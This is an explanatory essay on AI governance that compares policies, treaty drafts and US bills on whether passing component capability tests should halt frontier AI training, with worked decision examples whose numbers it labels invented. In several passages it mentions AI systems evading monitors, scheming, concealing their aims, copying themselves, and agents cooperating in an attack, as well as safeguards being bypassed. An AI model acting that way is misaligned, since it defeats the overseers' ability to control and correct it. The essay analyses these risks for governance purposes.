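In October 2024, Anthropic described the listed tasks as placeholders and reported that it had replaced them with tests it considered stronger. It also acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. The 2023 policy had called for a safety buffer, so that Anthropic would have warning well before further scaling took a model past the threshold. Anthropic found that its methods could not predict this with confidence, so it relied on rough estimates.

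Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. None is specific to replication or cyber intrusion, the two activities in which evaluators have best been able to compare component tasks with the full task.

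The policy also does not fix its tests in advance. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not follow. For misaligned systems, that argument may at first rely heavily on what the model cannot do, so failures on component tasks would be useful evidence. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would probably also need monitoring, restrictions on the model, and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive.

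This approach lets evaluators adopt better tests as they appear, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a developer has fallen short, because people can reasonably disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anyone can check a fixed threshold, such as a score above 50%. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

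### A threshold that a forecast can meet

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' AI progress, at the earlier rate, in one year, with automated research as a plausible cause of much of the increase. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the threshold would be an 81-fold gain in a year.

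Because expected progress counts, Anthropic can declare the threshold met without a test result showing that a current model has the ability. It did so in a securities filing of November 10, 2026, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which said the company had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that this model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

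Outsiders have little of the evidence they would need to check such a judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive access to the company. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Even unredacted, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

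Meeting the threshold does not automatically stop training. The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development only if it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

Anthropic made this change in February 2026 because it had come to see pausing as a collective problem. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. An international finding that triggered a halt would avoid this difficulty if it applied to every developer.

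### Acting because a test cannot rule out a capability

Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model would help novices with weapons. Anthropic applied the protections it calls ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT agent in July.

Anthropic later applied the same reasoning to automated research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold its policy then set. But it was finding it harder to rule this out with confidence, and doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

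METR's 2024 example protocol applies the same principle by counting a model as above any threshold that falls within its 95% interval. If the threshold is a 50% success rate and evaluators run the test ten times, with no reruns, two successes are enough to count the model as above the threshold, because its true success rate could still be about 51%. If evaluators instead had to show that the model was above the threshold, they would need nine successes. For any result from two to eight successes, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

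In these cases the companies accepted weak evidence as sufficient for limited responses, such as better safeguards or an extra report. These cases are precedents for acting under uncertainty, but not for halting training at every company on the same evidence.

### Warnings that come in stages

A rule can also require small responses early and larger ones later. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without better safeguards. Its early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches such a level. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for a cyber capability level but had not reached the level itself. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

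Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose a similar system for governments. They would break each dangerous capability into precursor capabilities and sort these into zones by how close they are to a red line, the point a model should not pass. Developers would report a precursor to national AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests found it, before releasing the model. The institutes would share the reports with institutes in other countries and protect them more strictly as the capability approached the red line, classifying them if necessary.

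In this scheme, a passed component test leads to an exchange of information. A false alarm would cause little disruption, because training would continue while the institutes investigated. The warning would also reach people in other countries, whereas a company's internal alert may not.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests six tripwires, which are capabilities that a developer agrees in advance to treat as triggers. If a model has one, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay deployment or development. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing over $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing over $10 billion. Two of the tripwires are for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyber operations, one for persuasion and one for AI research, but none is for replication.

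He pairs the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests that evaluators could in principle run within a year or so. In biology, for example, a limit eval might test whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. The 2025 randomised laboratory trial went only part of the way towards such a test. AISI's cyber ranges are closer to a limit eval for intrusion, though they lack active defenders.

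Karnofsky values easier tests mainly because failing them can rule out a dangerous capability. Once a model passes them, evaluators need harder tests, up to the limit eval. Passing the limit eval doesn't prove that the model has the capability, but no remaining practical test could settle the question, so Karnofsky thinks developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that it does and act accordingly.

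### Red lines without tests

International statements have been clearer about what AI systems should not be able to do than about how to determine whether they can do it. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries agreed on a set of red lines at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing. These include that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and that none should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

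Both lines concern ability, so a system could cross either one without causing harm. But the statement sets no test or pass mark for either. The 11 systems in the Fudan study had arguably crossed the replication line by early 2025, because each made a working copy of itself. One possible objection is that the researchers had approved the copying and supplied the login. For cyberattacks, tests on a simulated network can show whether a model can break in, but not how large the financial losses would be.

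The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Nobel laureates and former heads of state signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. It left the choice of lines to governments. Less than four weeks before the deadline, they do not appear to have reached such an agreement.

### Treaty drafts

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty comes closest to providing for an international finding that could halt development. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten set out a version of it in 2025. The treaty would require strict oversight of development above a certain amount of computing power, including audits of models, security and company governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The institutes would therefore have to decide what component tests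 can show. If a model passed all of them, one institute could call for a pause while another asked for more tests.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause a catastrophe, favours limits that need no capability test. MIRI's *Summary* describes a draft agreement that its governance team published in November 2025. The agreement would ban any training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, and any later-stage training that uses more than 10²³. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the main limit, so the agreement would ban frontier training from the start, regardless of what the models could do.

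Evidence of capabilities matters for training runs below the limits. *Article IV*, a version of the training rules on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires developers to report runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance. The treaty's agency may inspect versions of the model during training. If this monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe.

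This is the loosest wording in any of the proposals. It does not define "worrisome", and monitoring only has to indicate a problem. A model could meet that standard by passing a component test, or by behaving badly without having passed any test. But the power applies to training runs far smaller than those behind today's frontier models, so it is a precedent for acting on early signs in a world that has already banned frontier training.

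The two versions differ on whether a run needs explicit approval. Under *Article IV*, a run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period. In the version that MIRI summarises, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run on site. Either country's doubts would therefore be enough to block the run, even without evidence that the model was dangerous.

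MIRI's draft also lets the treaty's technical body test new models to decide whether the computing limits should change. The director-general could make emergency changes to key limits for up to 30 days, after which the changes would need approval from a council initially made up of the United States and China. Worrying test results could therefore lead to lower limits for everyone without a formal finding about any particular model. The results would be secret by default, so outsiders might be unable to judge whether a new limit was justified.

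### Limits on training loss and general ability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would commit not to go below an agreed loss, alongside limits on other measures, until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Like a limit on computing power, this could stop training even without evidence that a model had any dangerous capability.

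In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One drawback is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

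*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) shows that models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also argues that such a rule could push companies towards smaller models with heavier and possibly less safe later-stage training.

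Kaplan proposes three measures instead, according to Faisal:

- a score for general ability after all training, such as the Epoch index
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research

Auditors working inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that outsiders cannot use.

Of the three, the monitoring tests are the most like component tests, because evading a monitor is one step in escaping human control. They would add information that the general score probably lacks, since general ability predicted scheming only weakly in Apollo Research's tests. A limit on general ability alone could therefore allow a model that was unusually good at deception, or inclined to it.

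Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also prefer other limits to Pachocki's loss-based one. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a simple version of his limit would be good but worse than the alternatives, partly because companies could game it. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests using a general capability index with some private benchmarks, and letting third parties test companies' internal models. It also proposes that companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model's training ends before using it for AI research. That rule would need proof of a date rather than of a capability. The project describes all these measures as imperfect proxies for risk.

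Anthropic has already delayed training without a finding of danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. A voluntary delay needs no standard of proof, because the company that decides to delay also bears the consequences.

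### The American bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would give the US government power over dangerous models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for testing advanced AI. The bills differ in who does the testing and who has to prove what.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. In such a licensing system, unresolved doubt normally counts against the applicant, so the government might be able to block a release without proving that the model was dangerous. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

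The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the bill's emergency power as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

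Passing component tests would probably not meet that emergency standard. A model that can do many of the steps in a dangerous activity but cannot yet combine them may be a serious danger, but hardly an immediate one. Early warnings fit better with another part of the bill, which would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them. To set such a limit, CAISI would need a way to measure progress but would not have to show that a particular model was dangerous.

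The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures, including these slower powers, would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could act on an urgent danger but would have little power to respond to the gradual rise in ability that component tests are best at detecting.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It would let the government block dangerous models and would rely on independent testers, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would therefore decide which models are "dangerous" more by its own judgement than by a published pass mark.

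A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require much stronger evidence. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now. Component scores alone would rarely meet this standard, because a court would want to know when the harm would happen as well as whether it could.

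Most of these powers apply to releasing or using a model rather than training it. A blocked model would still exist, and its developer could continue training a successor unless the law also covered development.

### Who decides, on what evidence, and with what consequence

| Text | Who decides | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy (replaced) | Anthropic | 50% aggregate success on listed tasks, as an early sign of replication ability | Stronger safeguards, or a pause if they were not ready |
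| Anthropic's current threshold for AI research (voluntary) | Anthropic | Models able to replace its researchers, or progress observed or expected to double | A strong argument for safety; delay if Anthropic clearly leads |
| Google DeepMind's early-warning thresholds (voluntary) | Google DeepMind | Test results approaching a critical capability level | More testing and faster work on safeguards |
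| METR's 2024 protocol (an example for developers) | The developer | A 95% interval that includes the threshold | The model counts as above the threshold |
| Pistillo and Stix (proposal) | Developers report to AI safety institutes | Precursor capabilities found in internal tests | Information sharing, with stricter protection near a red line |
| Karnofsky (proposal) | Developers, under commitments made in advance | Success on the hardest practical test | Costly safeguards, and delay if they are not ready |
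| IDAIS red lines and the Global Call (statements) | Governments, once they agree | Not specified | Prohibition |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (proposal) | A network of AI safety institutes | Audits that show unacceptable risk | A pause in development |
| MIRI and *Article IV* (drafts) | The treaty's agency, with approval from inspectors in MIRI's version | Computing power above the limit; signs of "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour below it | A ban above the limit; a pause below it |
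| Pachocki's limits (proposal) | Each company | Pretraining loss and other measures | No further progress past the limit until oversight improves |
| Kaplan's measures (proposal) | Companies, with auditors checking the results | General ability, evasion of monitoring, and faster AI research | Limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Results from independent testers | No release without approval |
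| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The Commerce Secretary and CAISI | Government tests against federal standards; "serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders | Blocked release, emergency halts, and limits on growth in capabilities |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Results from independent testers, without binding federal standards | Power to block dangerous models |
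| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | A blocked model |

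## Should passing the parts be enough to halt AI training internationally?

Existing rules and treaty proposals offer little guidance on what to do when a model passes the component tests for a dangerous activity but nobody has seen it carry out the whole activity. An international body could halt frontier training everywhere, examine the model more closely, ask the developer to prove that the model is safe, or wait until the model has been shown to carry out the whole activity.

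### Four positions

The strictest position is that passing the parts is enough for a halt. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, comes close to it by letting an agency pause smaller training runs over "worrisome" capabilities. But it would stop frontier training without waiting for a model to pass a test. It advises against starting with smaller steps, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) also proposes limiting the scale of training from the start. The view that training may continue until a model passes the parts, and must then stop, is a reconstruction, because the writers who come closest to accepting such weak evidence want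 a halt without waiting for it.

A more moderate position is that passing the parts should trigger an inspection or a short hold on training, but that a halt needs more evidence. This position is also a reconstruction, though similar ideas exist. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, says in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that one use of dangerous-capability evaluations is to set thresholds that trigger security measures. The US government has also tried short holds, but on access to models rather than on training. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities.

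Instead of triggering a halt, passing the parts could shift the burden of proof to the developer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies do in other high-risk industries. Miotti and Wasil would place this burden on developers from the start, so using component tests to shift it is an adaptation of their proposal.

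A burden-shifting rule would fill a gap in the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose. They want AI safety institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they would require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. When a model passes the component tasks, the institutes will often be unable to establish either that it is safe or that it is dangerous. Under the rule, once a model passed these tasks, its developer would have to justify continuing to train it. Until then, the institutes would have to justify a pause.

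The last position is that only a demonstration of the whole dangerous task is enough to justify a halt. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Luca Righetti comes close to this view. He argues that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a step like pausing development. One example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Requiring a whole demonstration before any halt is stricter than Righetti's argument, which is mainly about which tests to build.

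### An example with invented numbers

The choice depends on how likely the model is to have the dangerous capability and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 10% of the models a body tests have the full capability. Of the models that have it, 90% pass the component tests, and so do 30% of the models that lack it. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the capability and 90 of them pass. Another 270 passes come from the 900 models without it. The chance that a model has the capability, given that it passed, is therefore

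90 / (90 + 270) = 25%

Of the 640 models that fail, 10 have the capability, or about 1.6%.

Now let C be the cost of a needless halt and L the net cost of a missed danger. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, a halt has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and continuing has an expected cost of p × L. A halt is the cheaper choice when

p > C / (C + L)

If missing a real danger is 20 times as bad as halting needlessly, a halt is justified when the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%. That probability is 25% for a model that passes the parts, so passing is enough for a halt.

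But the threshold is also below the 10% the body started with, so on these numbers the body should have stopped training before running any test. The practical effect of the test is to let training resume when a model fails it. The table shows how this changes with the costs.

| Cost of a missed danger | If the model passes | If it fails | If nobody has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 times C | Continue | Continue | Continue |
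| 3 to 9 times C | Halt | Continue | Continue |
| 9 to 63 times C | Halt | Continue | Halt |
| More than 63 times C | Halt | Halt | Halt |

Someone who thinks a missed danger could mean human extinction will probably be in the bottom row, where no component result changes the decision. This helps explain why MIRI's proposals rely so little on tests. Someone who thinks a halt would do great economic harm, or that the danger is limited, may be in the top row. Better tests would widen the two middle rows, but people in the top and bottom rows disagree mostly about how harmful a missed danger or a halt would be.

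The starting probability matters just as much. In this example, passing multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 3, and failing divides them by 7. If the body starts at 1%, a pass raises the probability only to 2.9%, below the 5% threshold. If it starts at 30%, a failure lowers the probability to 5.8%, which is still above the threshold, so training should stop even though the model failed. A treaty can fix the pass mark in advance, but governments would still disagree about the starting probability.

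Passing the component tasks also becomes weaker evidence of a dangerous capability as models improve, because more models will pass them without being able to do the full task. If 80% of models without the capability passed, a pass would raise the probability that a model has it from 10% to only 11%, compared with 67% if 5% of them passed.

The formula also assumes that a halt prevents the whole loss. A halt on training does nothing about an existing model unless it also restricts that model's use and release. If the halt prevents only a quarter of the loss, the threshold rises from 5% to 17%, and a pass is still enough. If it prevents only a tenth, the threshold rises to 33%, and a pass is no longer enough. A halt clause that covers only training therefore needs stronger evidence than one that also lets the body secure the model it has just tested.

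### Testing further before deciding

The body can also impose a short hold, during which training stops and evaluators run a more demanding test. Suppose a needless halt does 100 units of harm, a missed danger does 2,000 and a hold does 5. The model has passed the parts, so the probability that it is dangerous is 25%. In the more demanding test, the model attempts the whole activity, and 5% of models that lack the capability pass anyway because the setting is simplified.

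| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Continue training | 500 |
| Halt at once | 75 |
| Hold, with a follow-up test that catches 95% of dangerous models | 34 |
| Hold, with a follow-up test that catches 80% of dangerous models | 80 |

With these numbers, the hold is the best choice if the follow-up test misses fewer than about 13% of dangerous models, and slightly worse than an immediate halt otherwise. For example, if the test catches only 80% of dangerous models, a model that fails it still has a 6.6% chance of being dangerous. That is above the 5% threshold, so the body should halt training whatever the result.

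Completing the whole activity is the best evidence that a model is dangerous, but failing to complete it can be weak evidence of safety, as Claude Mythos Preview's early failure on AISI's industrial range showed. This is a problem for the view that only a whole demonstration is enough to halt training. A follow-up test should therefore allow many attempts and start some of them partway through.

The hold must also actually stop training and use of the model. If both continued during the follow-up test, and a dangerous model had a 10% chance of causing the loss before the result arrived, the expected loss would rise by roughly 50 units, enough to cancel the advantage of testing first.

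### Acting on incomplete evidence

The same choice between acting early and waiting appears throughout AI policy. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments risk entrenching measures that do not work if they act too early, or leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

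*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but also that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when the harm would be severe. The paper proposes to defer addressing risks that foreseeable improvements in AI do not make plausible, because safeguards are easier to design once people know how a capability will arise. By that reasoning, if a model passes the component tasks, governments have a reason to stop deferring the risk, even if the result does not show which measure to take.

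In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. They did not discuss halt findings, but few policies would be more committal than stopping frontier training worldwide, so their standard seems to favour waiting for more evidence than component scores alone.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, criticise that article and other calls for evidence-based policy. They worry that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to measure, that companies prefer not to disclose, or that have never happened before. Their example of an unprecedented failure is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on its tenth launch. The nine earlier successes were much less reassuring than they seemed, because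 they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 28%.

Casper and colleagues also distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not necessarily a decisive one. They draw the opposite conclusion about process regulation, because requirements such as registering models and commissioning outside risk assessments produce the missing evidence and usually cost little.

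A halt on training is clearly substantive and an inspection is clearly procedural, so on this reasoning passing the parts could justify an inspection long before it justified a halt. A short hold is harder to classify because it forbids training in order to gather evidence. Which one it resembles probably depends on its length. A three-week hold for a named test resembles an inspection, while a hold that the body can renew without limit resembles a halt.

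Developers may object that inspections will lead to heavier restrictions. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers to go further. That is a good reply for ordinary legislation, where each new restriction needs a new decision, but a weaker one for a treaty under which a bad inspection result automatically halts training. A treaty should therefore probably require a separate vote before any halt.

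In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Most component tests have easily checked answers, so scores on them could rise well before a model can carry out a long, messy activity. Kapoor and colleagues plan to run frequent open-ended tests instead, partly to get early warning of AI that automates AI research.

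Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat slowing AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. They would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In the invented example, if resilience halved the harm from a missed danger, the threshold for a halt would rise from about 5% to 9%. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a halt on training would prevent less harm.

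Hardening hospitals, power grids and software takes years, but a model that passes the component tasks may be only months from completing the whole task. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. A temporary halt would be one way to gain the time needed for hardening, so halting training and building resilience conflict less than the argument between their supporters suggests.

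### Would waiting leave enough time?

The main argument for acting when models pass the component tasks is that a demonstration of the complete dangerous capability may come too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) repeats a warning from the international scientific report on AI that waiting could make mitigation impossible if capabilities jump suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies the same concern to loss of control. If AI progress is extremely rapid and models often conceal their aims, waiting until the risk is clear may not leave enough time to solve the technical problems. The report also asks policymakers to weigh the costs of preparing for a risk that may never materialise.

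Component tests give warning only if precursor capabilities appear first. If a model can go from failing the parts to doing the whole task between two rounds of testing, a rule based on the parts will also be too late. The remedy is to test more often during training. In the cyber and self-replication tests, where progress was gradual, the parts gave roughly a year's warning. A hold of a few weeks would use up little of that, though the next warning could be much shorter.

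Requiring more steps before a halt could use up all the time available. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* makes this criticism of Amodei's proposal to pass transparency laws first and use what they reveal to write stricter rules later. The article calls the plan dangerously naive if powerful AI is one or two years away, as Amodei estimated, because governments move slowly. The same objection applies to a treaty under which passing the parts leads to an inspection and then a report, and only then do governments start to negotiate a halt.

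Governments could shorten the last step by preparing for it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis suggest that governments build the ability to carry out a coordinated halt in advance. If inspectors already knew where the large data centres were and could check what was running in them, a halt could start soon after the decision, so the body making that decision could spend longer gathering evidence.

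Governments that insist on seeing a whole capability demonstrated before they halt training may get that demonstration from an accident with a real target, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and cooperating before the attack.

Even a demonstration of the whole activity might not settle the argument. *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, an essay on AI red lines, criticizes how people argue about whether a model has a capability, and how to define it, after companies have already deployed the model. The Fudan team's replication result led to this kind of argument. A treaty could reduce the problem by defining the whole activity before anyone tests for it, including what the evaluators may supply and how long a copy has to survive.

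### False alarms and rival states

False alarms are the main argument against halting training because a model passes the parts alone. If 30% of models without the capability pass, a body that tests ten such models in a year should expect about three needless halts. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one is 97%. If a halt also requires passing the follow-up test from the example, which only 5% of the models that pass the parts without having the capability would pass, the chance falls to 14%.

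Repeated false alarms would also make later findings less credible. Hospitals have seen this with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the tool appeared accurate in its developer's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. An international body whose first two halts proved needless would probably struggle to get governments to comply with a third.

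Supporters of early action can reply that missing a real danger would damage the body's credibility even more. They can add that doctors can get many false alerts in a day, whereas a halt body would make a few decisions a year and could explain each one. Both replies have some merit, but they support a short hold at least as well as an immediate halt. A hold that ends with a published explanation may even build trust, because it shows that the body will let training resume.

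States may also suspect that a rival is using the finding to gain an advantage. A country that is behind might think a halt protects the leader's position, and the leader might think its rivals want time to catch up or will keep training in secret. A suspicious state could easily dispute component scores, because they depend on the evaluators' choice of tasks, scaffold and token limit.

Secret criteria would make the suspicion worse. In August 2026, Hiscott and colleagues reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but would not release it publicly. A government can use secret criteria for its own assessments, but it would have trouble using the results to persuade a rival to stop training.

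Scholefield and colleagues suggest that inspections by an international institution could reduce suspicion between states. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would require a majority of a 15-member council to approve a challenge inspection, which investigates a suspected violation. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto, so none of them could single-handedly block an inspection of its own laboratories. An outvoted state could still leave the treaty, and leaving would be easier to defend if the only evidence were component scores.

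Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the coalition, with verification central to it because the parties do not trust each other. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. If a halt depends on states that distrust each other, the evidence has to persuade them as well as justify the decision. A range test that evaluators from both countries had watched would probably persuade them more than a calculation showing that p is above 5%.

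### Which mistakes can be reversed?

Governments can lift a needless halt, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people around the world have downloaded them. This favours acting early when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, or when a model might copy itself outside its developer's control.

The argument is weaker for a closed model on secure servers. If the next test reveals a danger, the developer can still switch off access, so a short delay may do little harm. But an intruder could steal the weights, or the model could do damage before anyone noticed. A rule might therefore require less evidence to block the release of weights than to stop training. Blocking a release also affects only one developer.

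A halt may also be hard to lift. Staff leave, investors withdraw, and governments that benefit from the halt may vote to keep it. Even Transformer, which criticises Amodei's plan as too slow, grants that laws are hard to undo. An automatic end date would help, because the body would have to make a new case for each extension.

The evidence may still be unclear when the halt is due to end. If training then resumes by default, the developer gains from slow or inconclusive tests. If the halt continues by default, the developer has a reason to cooperate, but the body has less reason to hurry. In the invented example, a model that fails the weaker follow-up test still has a 6.6% chance of being dangerous, so it would be reasonable to continue the halt until the developer provided better evidence.

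Developers may not be able to prove that their systems are safe. Miotti and Wasil would ideally require proof that a developer understands how its system reaches conclusions, but they acknowledge that this is impossible in practice. Nuclear regulators can ask for a numerical estimate of risk, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has set a goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core. Evaluators cannot yet calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. If the standard of proof were that high, shifting the burden of proof to developers would amount to a permanent halt.

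The body would also have to check whatever the developer submitted. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, developers' decisions about which risks are acceptable. A burden-shifting rule would therefore need to give inspectors access to the final model, because otherwise the developer would in effect be judging its own proof.

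### Where the parts come close to the whole

A single rule for every danger would be a mistake, because component tests are much better evidence for some capabilities than for others. Evaluators also cannot safely test some activities as a whole.

| Danger | How close the parts come to the whole | Can evaluators test the whole? | What passing the parts could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber intrusion | Fairly close for small, undefended networks; less so where defenders respond | Yes, on a cyber range | A short hold for range tests with active defenders |
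| Self-replication | Close for copying onto prepared machines; unclear for earning money and surviving removal | Mostly, on an isolated network | A short hold, and a block on releasing the weights |
| Scheming | Not close; precursor tests predicted it poorly | Largely, in simulated workplaces | Direct tests, whether or not the model passes the precursors |
| Biological weapons | Not close for beginners in 2025; uncertain for newer models | No | Inspection, restricted access and a burden of proof on the developer |
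| Automated AI research | Close for engineering; not close for judgement | Partly, but the test is slow and hard to score | Inspection of the developer's own research, and a hold if progress is speeding up |

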